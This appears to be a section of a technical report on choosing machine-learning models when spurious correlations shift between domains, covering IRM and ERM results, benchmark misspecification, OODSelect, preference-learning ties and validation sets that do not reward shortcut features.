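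Grunenwald and colleagues chose the strength of the IRM penalty by target accuracy, so these figures are better than IRM would reach without target labels. The confounding rows are also less certain than the others. In the penalty search results, ERM outperforms IRM on the target at every noise level under confounding, which contradicts the main results.

The same search shows the effect of label noise. On news articles with a label-generated shortcut and no label noise, ERM had a target accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 73.3% for IRM at the penalty strength used for the main results. With 25% label noise, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM had 80.5%. This agrees with the Colored MNIST calculation, in which source validation fails only when the shortcut is more accurate than the invariant feature.

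Grunenwald and colleagues also tested an association that already existed in the data, between gender and profession in short biographies. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and selected biographies so that gender matched the usual pattern in 99% of cases in one source domain, 80% in the other, and 0% in the target. They also flipped 25% of the training labels, because the text otherwise indicates the profession so clearly that gender matters little. Average target accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM.

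Another experiment added actors' names to film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. Source accuracy was 75.5% for ERM and 73.3% for IRM with a strong penalty. When the names pointed to the wrong label, accuracy was 57.4% for ERM and 67.1% for IRM. On reviews without inserted names, however, ERM reached 75.9% and IRM 71.6%. Source validation would select ERM, which is a mistake only if the target contains enough misleading names.

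### Preference learning

The problem also arises when developers train language models on human preferences. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. If the better answers also tend to be longer, for example, the model can learn to favour length. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study adding ties to the training data as a remedy. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious feature. Each answer is equally likely to be marked as better, so the feature doesn't help predict which one is marked.

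They measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the training distribution, and on "clean" pairs where the spurious feature carries no information about which answer is better. The table compares training without ties and with all available ties:

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, log-linear model | 86.0% → 84.2% | 71.0% → 81.1% |
| Safe and unsafe answers with inserted emojis, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.1% → 92.6% | 71.1% → 84.0% |
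| Choosing the better hotel, Llama-3.2-1B | 97.8% → 97.9% | 73.4% → 95.8% |

In the first two tasks, source validation would reject the ties and keep the model that relies more on the shortcut. A small neural network trained on artificial data showed the same slight drop in accuracy on held-out pairs, from 83.7% to 82.8%.

On the hotel task, by contrast, the ties did not measurably lower held-out accuracy. The two models differed by 0.1 points, which is well within sampling error for 2,000 test pairs, so choosing by source validation would be more or less a matter of chance. When the correlation reversed, the model trained without ties had an accuracy of 30.5% and the one trained with them had 95.3%. In a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, the ties raised held-out accuracy on this task from 96.1% to 97.6%, so source validation would have led to the right choice.

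The drop in source accuracy on the emoji task also depended on how Moya and colleagues trained the model. For the figures in the table, they started from the pretrained Llama and trained it on the original pairs and the ties together. When they instead continued training the model that had already learned from the original pairs, it reached 96.4% on held-out pairs and 81.7% on clean ones. So they could get most of the improvement without losing any source accuracy.

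### Which shortcuts occurred naturally

The most dramatic results come from data in which researchers built the shortcut or arranged its reversal:

| Origin of the shortcut and the shift | Data |
|---|---|
| Researchers created or inserted the shortcut | Waterbirds, the label-generated and confounding text experiments, actors' names, all the preference-learning tasks |
| The feature already existed, and researchers selected examples to strengthen and then reverse its link with the label | The selection-bias text experiments, gender and profession |
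| Researchers did not manipulate the feature or its link with the label | Camelyon17, WildTime-arXiv, CivilComments, Yearbook, MIMIC-Readmission |

The engineered experiments are good evidence that source validation fails when a strong shortcut reverses, but they don't show how often that happens. The datasets in the last row are more direct evidence of that, and their results are mixed. WildTime-arXiv has a clear trade-off between source and target accuracy, while Camelyon17 has one that is hard to see among ordinary ERM models. In the other three datasets, the trade-off ranges from pronounced in fine-tuned CivilComments models to practically absent in MIMIC-Readmission. Miller and colleagues also found many cases where target accuracy rises with source accuracy. Given these results, source accuracy is a reasonable first guide to target accuracy on natural data, but not one to rely on without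 checking.

### Making the plot

An engineer can make the same kind of plot for a particular project, given some labelled data from outside the source domains:

1. Collect labelled examples from at least one other domain. With 1,000 examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about 1.4 points, which is enough to see a large trade-off but not a small one.
2. Save checkpoints throughout training, including early ones, and repeat the training with several seeds.
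3. Add models that are likely to use different features, such as ones trained with an invariance penalty, with augmentation or with a penalty for similarity.
4. Plot source accuracy against accuracy in the other domain for every model, without removing those that score badly in the source. Use a separate plot for each pretrained network.
5. Enlarge the part of the plot with the highest source accuracies, and look at the slope there.

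If the points rise all the way to the right-hand edge, source validation is a sensible way to choose a model for this kind of shift. If they form a vertical line, source accuracy can't distinguish between the candidates, and the engineer needs another criterion. If they fall near the right-hand edge, source validation will choose a worse model than the best one available, and the difference in height between those two models' points is the target accuracy lost.

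Varied models matter in the third step because a plot of similar models can hide a negative relationship between source and target accuracy. Fully trained ERM networks on Colored MNIST, for example, would form a tight cluster with no visible slope. Adding a grayscale network would reveal the relationship, since its source accuracy would be lower and its target accuracy higher.

The result applies only to shifts like the one in the plot. Miller and colleagues found that when the line rose for one shift, it often rose for similar shifts, such as several new versions of CIFAR-10. But if a spurious correlation holds in the extra domain and reverses in the target, the line will rise and the engineer will still choose the wrong model.

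## Checking whether a benchmark can reveal the failure

On published benchmarks, models with higher source accuracy usually have higher target accuracy too, which may suggest that spurious features seldom do much harm. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, disagree. They argue that most of these benchmarks contain no shift under which relying on a spurious feature lowers accuracy, so good results on them can't show that a model is safe from one. They call such a benchmark misspecified. (Teney and colleagues use the word for something else, candidates that source validation ranks wrongly.)

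Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, gives an example from chest X-rays. In one dataset, images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can miss patients who still need treatment. But if the target hospital also takes most of its X-rays after treatment, the tube is a good cue there too, and the model will score well.

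### How much a correlation has to weaken

A benchmark is useful only if, in the target domain, the spurious correlation reverses or its signal-to-noise ratio falls far enough, according to a 2024 workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*.

A calculation shows how far that is. Take the two independent, normally distributed features from the earlier example. The invariant one gives 75% accuracy in both domains, and the spurious one gives 85% in the source. Let u and v be the probits of these accuracies, 0.67 and 1.04, and let v′ be the probit of the spurious feature's accuracy in the target. The best source classifier gives the two features weights of u and v. If the amount of noise stays the same, using the spurious feature does harm when:

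(u² + v·v′) / √(u² + v²) < u

The left side is the probit of the target accuracy with both features, and the right side is the same for the invariant feature alone. The table shows the accuracies for several targets:

| Spurious feature alone | Both features | Invariant feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (no change) | 89% | 75% |
| 75% | 82% | 75% |
| 64% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 64% | 75% |
| 15% (reversal) | 31% | 75% |

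In the second row, the classifier that uses both features is still the better one, even though it loses seven points. A benchmark with this target would therefore favor models that rely on the spurious feature. Using that feature hurts only when its own accuracy falls below 64%. If the noise grows instead and nothing else changes, using the feature starts to hurt when the noise's standard deviation has increased by a factor of about 2.1, which lowers the feature's accuracy to 69%.

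According to Salaudeen and colleagues, source and target accuracy can't have a strong positive correlation when the condition holds. A clear rising line in a plot of the two therefore suggests that the benchmark is misspecified. The absence of a line is weaker evidence that the benchmark is sound, because differences between random seeds can also scatter the points. A sound benchmark doesn't have to produce a falling line, either. For example, if the spurious feature were 60% accurate in the target, giving it a small weight would raise target accuracy from 75% to 76%, while giving it the full source weight would lower it to 72%.

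### Which benchmarks pass

Salaudeen and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts. Most showed accuracy on the line, and only a few were well specified. They recommend finding more well-specified datasets by looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can change who comes to hospital and why, and break associations found in older records.

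Whether a dataset can reveal the failure depends on which domains are sources and which is the target. Colored MNIST can reveal it when the −90% domain is the target, but not with the other two targets, where source validation picks a good model. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the worst accuracy on Colored MNIST was still very different from the typical accuracy after a fourth domain was added at +70%, but the two were much closer when the added domain was at −80%.

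The two-rule calculation explains this. Suppose the sources are equal in size and −90% is the target. With the +70% domain added to the sources, the colour rule is right for 80% of the source images, still more often than the shape rule. With the −80% domain added instead, the colour rule is right for only 63%, less often than the shape rule, so both ordinary training and source validation favour shape.

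*Understanding Domain Generalization* found that methods with a theoretical advantage over ERM under label noise did not necessarily beat it on real data, and conjectured that spurious correlations may harm ERM less in practice than in synthetic experiments. A rising line is as consistent with this conjecture as with a misspecified benchmark. If researchers call every benchmark with a rising line misspecified, no natural dataset can count as evidence that harmful shifts are rare. Benchmarks chosen because they have no such line are useful for finding out which models perform well under a harmful shift, but they would overstate how often such shifts occur.

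### Searching for hidden failures with OODSelect

A rising line is an average over all the target examples, and it can hide some on which better source models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source domains and measure their accuracy on held-out source data.
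2. Record which target examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S and give each target example a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise the following quantity:

correlation(source accuracy, weighted target accuracy) + λ · (S − sum of weights)²

The correlation is between probit-transformed accuracies across models. The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and most weights end up near 0 or 1, so they pick out a subset. The search needs labels for the target examples, but not for backgrounds or patient groups. Because it uses target labels, it is a tool for examining benchmarks, and using it to choose a model would be a form of oracle selection.

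The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower for each target:

| Target | Models trained | Target examples | Largest subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from one institution | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS, one photo collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
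| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita, one camera location | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

A correlation of −0.3 is weak, since source accuracy accounts for only 9% of the variation in target accuracy. Smaller subsets often show a much stronger negative correlation. For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.85 on all 71,433 images, −0.46 on the subset of 55,000 and −0.99 on a subset of 30,000. For CivilComments, it was 0.98 on the full target and −0.96 on the subset of 25,000.

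*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT EECS article, reports that some of the best X-ray models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. "Worst" here refers to average accuracy over that subset, so these models didn't necessarily do worse on each patient in it.

Suppose a strong model is ten percentage points less likely than a weak one to be right about four patients out of ten, and 20 points more likely to be right about the other six. The strong model is better overall. On a subset of those four patients and one of the six, it is four points worse on average, although it is better for one of the five. The largest subsets can therefore include many examples on which better source models also do better in the target. A correlation also doesn't measure how large the differences in accuracy are.

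### Whether the search creates the pattern

With this many examples to choose from, a search can find a subset where accuracy falls as source accuracy rises, even in pure noise. Suppose 1,080 models with different source accuracies classified the 71,433 X-rays by flipping coins. On about half of the X-rays, models with higher source accuracy would by chance be right slightly less often. Averaging over that half would cancel most of the other noise, so accuracy on those X-rays would have a correlation of about −0.98 with source accuracy. For new coin-flipping models, the correlation on the same X-rays would be about zero.

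Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore used 60% of their models for the search, 20% to choose among its results and the remaining 20% for the final measurements. The correlation of −0.99 on 30,000 X-rays comes from models that were not used in the search, so chance selection can't explain it. Random subsets of the same size had a correlation of 0.85, the same as the full target.

However, the models in the final group were often close relatives of those in the search, such as a larger version of the same network. When the test was repeated with whole families of architectures kept on one side of the split, the pattern weakened but did not disappear. The example given is again the X-ray data, where the effect is strongest, so it is less certain that the weaker patterns in other datasets would survive this test.

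The pattern disappeared for vision-language models that had no training on the source domains. Their accuracy on the source data correlated positively with their accuracy on the selected subsets, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn that this is not evidence of robustness, because both sets of images were either new to these models or already in their training data. The result does suggest that the subsets are misleading mainly for models trained on these sources, as one would expect if those models had learned a shortcut there.

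Other explanations are possible, and the experiments rule out some of them:

- **One class dominates the subset.** A model that diagnoses disease more readily does worse on healthy patients, so a subset of mostly healthy patients could produce a falling line. In the X-ray data, though, 39% of the subset and 38% of the full target had no abnormal finding.
- **The examples look unusual.** Choosing the target images that differed most from the source images often gave positive correlations.
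- **The examples are hard for every model.** The most frequently misclassified examples usually gave correlations near zero, although they ranged from −0.30 to −0.44 for sets of 2,500 to 10,000 X-rays.
- **Some labels are wrong.** A better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label, so labelling errors could also produce a falling line. The comparison with the hardest examples doesn't fully exclude this, because weak models may often agree with a wrong label.

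It is also hard to tell what the selected examples have in common, so OODSelect can show that better source models fail on part of a target without identifying the feature responsible. In Terra Incognita, the subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded images were more like the source data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. In the X-ray data, a category of pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) was more common in the subset (68%) than in the full target (61%). Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tried to describe the subsets automatically with language models, but the descriptions were unreliable. One description for VLCS, whose images show birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, was "x-ray or radiographic".

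### The case for limiting concept shift

Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *NICO++*, recommend almost the opposite kind of benchmark, one with a large covariate shift and a small concept shift. Their measure of covariate shift is a more general version of ½d, the divergence term in the bound from Ben-David and colleagues. To measure concept shift, they ask how often the correct labelling rules for the two domains disagree. For any classifier in the class under consideration, they prove that:

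target error ≤ source error + covariate shift + concept shift

Concept shift takes the place of λ in the earlier bound.

They want concept shift to be small so that the task is solvable. If circles belong to class A in the source and class B in the target, no model can learn the target rule from source data. Researchers would then learn little about how well methods generalise by comparing them. They also argue that a strong concept shift makes target accuracy vary more with the hyperparameters, so researchers have more to gain by tuning on the target.

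Their own dataset has about 232,000 photographs of 80 categories. All the categories share ten contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Of the nine datasets they compared, it had the largest covariate shift and the smallest concept shift.

Colored MNIST is close to the other extreme. An image's colour indicates its most probable label in the sources, but the opposite label is most probable in the target, so the labelling rules disagree on every image. Its concept shift is 1, the maximum, and its covariate shift is 0.375. But a model can still use shape, unlike in the example with the circles.

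For photographs, a benchmark could in principle satisfy both groups. If cows and camels swapped backgrounds in the target, the correlation between background and label would reverse, but the labelling rule for whole photographs would stay the same. But Zhang, He and colleagues estimate the labelling rules by training models on each domain. If those models relied on the background, this benchmark would appear to have a large concept shift. The shared contexts in *NICO++* probably don't test such a reversal, because each includes all 80 categories, so grass is little help in identifying a cow.

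The disagreement comes from different ideas of what a benchmark should measure. Zhang, He and colleagues want to measure how well a method recognises familiar categories in new surroundings, while Salaudeen and colleagues want to find out whether a model will fail when a cue it learned to rely on becomes misleading. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. *OoD Bench* (2022) compared algorithms on two groups of benchmarks, each dominated by a different kind of shift, and found that strengths on one kind came with limitations on the other.

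More consistent comparisons don't solve this problem. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) tests nine methods for combining several kinds of input, with the same data splits, hyperparameters and model selection throughout. It adds tests with corrupted and missing inputs. These checks are useful, but a model can pass them and still depend on a correlation that will reverse.

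### What a report must contain

Even when a benchmark includes a harmful shift, readers can miss the failure if researchers leave out important details. A report should give:

1. the accuracy on each target domain, with the source accuracy beside it
2. the procedure for selecting hyperparameters and checkpoints
3. the range of settings searched, and how the researchers chose it
4. every use of target data, including indirect ones.

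Readers need the accuracy for each target, because an average can hide a target where accuracy is 10%. Source accuracies help readers see whether the selected model did well in the sources and badly in the target. Ideally, researchers would publish source and target accuracies for every candidate, so that readers could also see whether the selection procedure rejected a better model.

The search range matters because researchers can use target data to set it. In the earlier Colored MNIST calculation, source validation selects a good model if the minimum penalty is high enough. Researchers who set that minimum after seeing target results could truthfully report that they used source validation, but their result would also depend on the target data.

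In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu and colleagues warn that DomainBed's standard protocol still allows this kind of leakage. They recommend testing each trained model on several target domains, because it is harder to tune one model to all of them. On three domains of NICO++, oracle selection raised average accuracy over source validation by 1.26 points when a separate model was selected for each target, and by 0.72 points when the same model was used for all three. On three other domains, the gain fell from 0.49 points to 0.10.

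These gains are far smaller than the 48 points that oracle selection added for IRM on the reversed target of Colored MNIST. The worry that leakage inflates scores more under concept shift is therefore justified. Undisclosed tuning can also do the most to hide the failure on the benchmarks best able to reveal it.

Another reason to test on several targets is that a high score on one reversed target doesn't prove that a model ignores the spurious feature. In the clinical experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a model trained on data from the test region performed exceptionally well there by relying on the artificial feature in its reversed form. A second target where the correlation had its original sign would reveal that reliance.

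Pretraining can also leak information about the target. Yu and colleagues took a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs and compared two ways of adapting it to the source domains, training only the last layer or the whole network. If the source data were teaching the network most of what it needed, training all of it should work better. The average target accuracies on OfficeHome, which has pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles, were:

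| Pretraining | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs with labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| MoCo-v2, which uses no labels | 43.4% | 57.3% |

With labelled pretraining, the network did slightly better when it learned less from the sources, so much of its target accuracy probably came from ImageNet. The effect depended on how closely the target resembled ImageNet. On the PACS sketches, which resembled it least, training the whole network gave 77.1% accuracy and training only the last layer gave 45.9%. Yu and colleagues recommend pretraining without labels, or no pretraining, for comparing domain generalisation algorithms.

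Models pretrained on huge web datasets raise a similar problem. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that these datasets cover so many domains that they may include the test domain. An engineer may still have good reason to use such a model, but its benchmark score could overstate how well it will do in a domain that is new to it. A report should therefore describe the model's pretraining data.

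## Choosing a validation set that does not reward the spurious feature

An engineer can use a validation set where relying on colour doesn't improve the score, instead of ordinary source data. There are several ways to get such a set, each requiring different information. The engineer first has to decide which target domains to expect, because the shape rule is the better choice only if a reversal is likely enough or harmful enough.

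### How likely a reversal has to be

Suppose the correlation reverses in the target with probability v, and otherwise the target resembles the pooled sources. The shape rule is 75% accurate either way. The expected accuracy of the colour rule is:

0.85(1 − v) + 0.10v = 0.85 − 0.75v

The colour rule's expected accuracy is higher than 75% when v, the probability that the target is reversed, is below 0.10/0.75, or 13.3%. An engineer who expects one target in twenty to be reversed, and who cares only about average accuracy, should therefore use the colour rule, which is what source validation picks. Mixing the two rules doesn't help, because a candidate that follows colour on a fraction t of the conflicts has an expected accuracy of 0.75 + (0.10 − 0.75v)t, which is linear in t and therefore highest at t = 0 or t = 1.

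In the notation used earlier, the break-even probability is (q − a)/(q − r), which rises if the feared change is milder. If colour might become useless instead of reversing, r is 50%, and the engineer should prefer colour as long as the probability of that change is below 28.6%.

Averages may be the wrong thing to care about, though. A company with classifiers in 100 hospitals might not accept five where the diagnosis is wrong nine times out of ten, however well the other 95 do. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, compare three criteria: the average risk over domains, the risk in the worst domain, and a quantile of the risk. The α-quantile is the lowest level that a candidate's risk stays within in at least a fraction α of domains. In the example, the colour rule has an error rate of 15% in ordinary targets and 90% in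 reversed ones, so its α-quantile is 15% as long as v is at most 1 − α. The criteria then disagree about when to use it:

| Criterion | Prefers the colour rule when |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | v is below 13.3% |
| Median (α = 0.5) | v is at most 50% |
| 90% quantile | v is at most 10% |
| 99% quantile | v is at most 1% |
| Worst case | v is zero |

A quantile does not reflect how low accuracy falls beyond it. At v = 40%, selecting by the median still picks the colour rule, although that rule's expected accuracy is only 55%. Selecting by the worst case instead gives a one-in-a-million domain as much weight as a common one, and the result depends entirely on which domains the engineer considers possible. If shape could reverse too, guessing would have the best worst-case accuracy.

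In Eastwood and colleagues' experiments, the choice of criterion sometimes mattered a great deal. They trained networks to minimise an estimated quantile, a method they call EQRM. On a dataset of molecules, EQRM with α = 0.99 had a slightly higher average risk than ERM (0.053 against 0.051), but its risk in the worst test domain was 7.16, compared with 16.04 for ERM. The test domains contain fewer than four molecules on average, so the worst-domain risk is based on very little data. On camera-trap photographs, EQRM with α = 0.9 had both a lower average risk and a lower 90% quantile than ERM.

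### Estimating the quantile from the sources

The quantile can also serve as a validation score, much like the penalised scores discussed earlier. One version of the estimate fits a normal distribution to a candidate's risks in the source domains. The colour rule's error rates of 0.10 and 0.20 have a mean of 0.15 and a sample standard deviation of 0.071, and the shape rule's are both 0.25. The estimated quantile is therefore lower for shape when:

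0.15 + 0.071z > 0.25

Here z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to α. The inequality holds when z exceeds 1.41, or α exceeds about 92%. So we can use this score to select the shape rule without any target data.

It does so without predicting the reversal. At α = 0.95, it estimates the colour rule's error at 27%, but the actual error in the reversed target is 90%. If colour were right 84% of the time in one source and 86% in the other, z would have to exceed 7 for the same result, which would require a stricter α than anyone would choose. Eastwood and colleagues say that α has a precise meaning only with many domains, but that with a few it still controls how cautious the choice is.

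The same goes for estimating v. If 13.3% of all domains were reversed, two randomly drawn sources would both be ordinary 75% of the time, so seeing no reversal in two sources is little evidence that none will occur. It would take 21 sources for the probability that all are ordinary to fall below 5%. The sources also have to be drawn at random from the population where the model will be used. Eastwood and colleagues admit that this is rarely true, since hospitals share funders and suppliers. They suggest picking 100 American hospitals at random, training on them, and then deploying to all American hospitals.

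### How four kinds of validation score rank the candidates

If the engineer decides to guard against a reversal, the next step is to find a score that falls when a candidate relies on colour. Colour and label together divide the images into four groups, such as red digits with label 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the four group accuracies, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of them. The Colored MNIST probabilities give these scores:

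| Candidate | Pooled sources | Balanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Reversed domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape rule | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follows colour on half of the conflicts | 80% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Colour rule | 85% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Same answer every time | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Opposite of the colour rule | 15% | 50% | 0% | 90% |

Balanced accuracy measures how well a candidate would do if colour did not predict the label, not how well it would do after a reversal. The half-and-half candidate has higher balanced accuracy than one that always gives the same answer, but is less accurate in the reversed domain. Worst-group accuracy is stricter. As a candidate relies less on shape and more on colour, its worst-group accuracy drops by three points for each point of balanced accuracy it loses.

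### With labels for the spurious feature

Both group scores need a colour label for every validation image, but no data from the target domain. A small set of these labels may help more in validation than in training. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that knowing the groups mattered most for selecting models. For training, subsampling or reweighting the data to balance the classes or groups worked as well as the best specialised methods.

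The difficulty is that a strong spurious correlation leaves few images in the two groups where colour disagrees with the label. These rare groups are the ones that expose the colour rule. With 1,000 validation images and equally common labels, they have the following sizes:

| Colour agrees with the label | Images in each rare group | Standard error of the shape rule's accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
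| 85% of the time | 75 | 5.0 points |
| 90% | 50 | 6.1 points |
| 98% | 10 | 13.7 points |
| 99.8% | 1 | 43.3 points |

Group-balanced accuracy gives half of the total weight to the few images whose colour disagrees with the label, and worst-group accuracy can depend on a single group of them. If a model's accuracy on a rare group is 75%, estimating it with a standard error of five points requires 75 images from that group. When colour agrees with the label 98% of the time, each of the two rare groups is 1% of the data, so an engineer has to collect about 7,500 images to get 75 from each.

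Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested selection under such conditions. In most of their datasets, they made the spurious feature agree with the label 98% of the time and used only 200 validation images, which left two in each rare group. They first trained ordinary networks and kept the checkpoint with the highest ordinary validation accuracy:

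| Task | Spurious feature | Validation accuracy | Balanced validation accuracy | Balanced test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 92.0% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Tumour or healthy tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 99.0% | 75.0% | 55.3% |

In three of the four tasks, two images per rare group were enough to detect a badly biased network. But in the tumour task, the network misclassified both images in one rare group and got both right in the other, which made it look 20 points better than it was.

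Choosing among many corrected networks was harder. One correction method removes the direction in a network's features that encodes the spurious feature, and the engineer has to choose which layer to remove it from. In a version of the hair-colour task with one rare group, balanced validation accuracy was highest for layer 1, but test accuracy was highest for layer 6.

When many networks are compared, a poor one can classify all four rare images correctly by luck. A network that is right on 75% of rare images gets all four right 32% of the time. One that is right on 30% does so only 0.8% of the time, but among 100 such networks with independent errors, there is a 56% chance that at least one does. Delzer and Bender suggest that methods with few settings to tune suffered less because they offered fewer chances for a lucky pick.

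An engineer can detect this problem by resampling the validation set with replacement and checking whether the same candidate still ranks first. A second spurious feature is harder to notice. If a coloured border also predicted the label 85% of the time, independently of colour given the label, a candidate that relied on the border would score 85% in every colour group and outscore the shape rule.

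Inferring the missing labels automatically is risky too. Delzer and Bender clustered heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. The clusters recovered background brightness almost perfectly, but produced no usable labels for gender. In the smiling task, only 20% of the images assigned to one rare group belonged there. Validation with those labels selected a network with 57.0% balanced test accuracy, compared with 68.7% for the network chosen with true labels. Another of the 20 top-scoring networks was about as good as the one chosen with true labels.

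### Balancing without labels for the spurious feature

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, build a balanced validation set from source data without colour labels:

1. Train a network to summarise each image so that the summary and the class label together predict which source domain the image came from.
2. For each validation image, find the image with the most similar summary and the opposite label.
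3. Put both images in the new validation set, and choose the candidate with the highest accuracy on it.

On Colored MNIST, the first step should isolate colour because, given the label, colour helps predict which source a digit came from and shape adds nothing. A red digit with label 1 comes from the 90% source with probability 0.9/1.7, or 53%, and a green one with probability 0.1/0.3, or 33%. Without the label, colour would barely help predict the source, because about half of the digits are red in both sources. If the matching works, each red digit with label 1 is paired with a red digit with label 0, so the colour rule scores 50% and the shape rule still scores 75%.

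Li and colleagues also used the same matching to balance the training batches. Accuracy on the reversed target was:

| Algorithm | Source validation | Balanced validation | Balanced validation and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 30.7% | 69.7% |
| IRM | 10.2% | 40.1% | 67.6% |
| VREx | 10.2% | 49.9% | 68.3% |
| CORAL | 9.9% | 33.2% | 68.0% |
| CDANN | 10.2% | 45.9% | 66.4% |

Balanced validation helped every algorithm, but none reached 50% until the training data were also balanced. The ERM result is consistent with a candidate model that follows colour on 68% of the conflicts. That model would have a balanced accuracy of about 58%, so it would score higher than guessing in balanced validation, although guessing would do better in the reversed target.

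The method assumes that the spurious correlation differs between the sources. If colour were equally reliable in both, the summary need not contain it, the partners would be arbitrary, and validation would again favour the colour rule. The method also assumes that nothing useful differs between the sources once the label is known. If one hospital's patients had more advanced disease, the summary could include signs of severity, and matching on them would remove valid evidence.

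Matching doesn't add new information about the rare groups. Of 10,000 validation images, 1,500 have a colour that disagrees with the label, and each of these appears 6.7 times on average in the balanced set. Treating the pairs as independent would understate the uncertainty in the score.

To detect a failure, the engineer can check whether the summary predicts the domain better than the label alone does, though on Colored MNIST the best possible accuracy is only 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. The engineer can also look at some pairs to see what the partners have in common.

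### A reversed domain used only for validation

Sometimes the engineer has data from a place or period where the correlation is reversed. On such a domain the colour rule scores 10% and the shape rule 75%, a much wider gap than balanced accuracy gives. Validating on this data requires no colour labels, but the engineer must know enough to recognise the reversal.

Whether to keep the reversed images out of training depends on how many there are. By the same arithmetic as for v, adding them to the training pool makes the shape rule more accurate than the colour rule once they exceed 13.3% of the total. With 50,000 ordinary source images, that takes about 7,700 reversed ones. A larger set is probably more useful in training, where it also improves the candidate models. A few hundred images would have little effect in training, but are plenty for distinguishing models that use shape from those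 that use colour in validation.

Validating only on the reversed domain can overcorrect. The opposite of the colour rule scores 90% there, so validation would select it over the shape rule, even though it would be only 15% accurate in an ordinary target domain. If the engineer knows the highest accuracy that shape allows, a score well above it is a warning sign. A safer method is to score each candidate on both the ordinary sources and the reversed domain, then choose the one whose lower score is highest. The lower scores are 75% for the shape rule, 10% for the colour rule and 15% for its opposite, so this method selects the shape rule.

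A validation domain that reverses the wrong feature does not prevent choosing a model that relies on the spurious one. If candidate models with higher source accuracy also score higher on the supposedly reversed domain, either they don't rely on the feature that changed or the change is too weak to matter.

### A few labelled examples from the target

Labelled target examples remove the need to guess what the target is like. Using them to choose a model is a form of oracle selection, but an engineer deploying a product has no reason to avoid it.

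Very few are needed to separate the two pure rules. On a random image from the reversed target, only shape is right with probability 0.675 and only colour with probability 0.025. The Chernoff bound limits the chance that colour ties or wins on n images:

P(colour ties or wins) ≤ (0.30 + 2√(0.675 × 0.025))ⁿ

For ten images the bound is about 0.3%, and the exact probability is about 0.07%.

Yet Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that limiting the size of the oracle's test set gave unacceptably high variance. They give no figures, but the difference in the task probably explains the high variance. They were choosing among many trained networks, some close in accuracy, and wanted results stable enough to compare algorithms.

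Suppose one candidate uses shape and 20 others guess independently. With ten target images, the shape candidate has the single highest score only about 30% of the time, because at least one guesser usually ties or beats it by luck. With 100 images, the chance of that is well below 1%. Separating candidates that differ by only a few points takes far more images. For 20 candidates and ten examples, the Hoeffding margin given at the beginning of this report is 58 points, which is too wide for a useful guarantee.

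An engineer with ten labeled target examples should compare two or three deliberately different candidates, such as an ERM network and one trained with a strong invariance penalty. If leaving out a few examples changes which candidate scores best, the sample is too small for that comparison. The examples also have to represent the target, and ten scans from one morning may not, because they may share a machine or a ward.

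### When every candidate follows colour

None of these validation sets can select a shape model if training didn't produce one, but they can show that it is missing. If the best balanced accuracy is close to 50%, or the best worst-group accuracy is close to zero, the engineer should change the training instead of searching for a better score.

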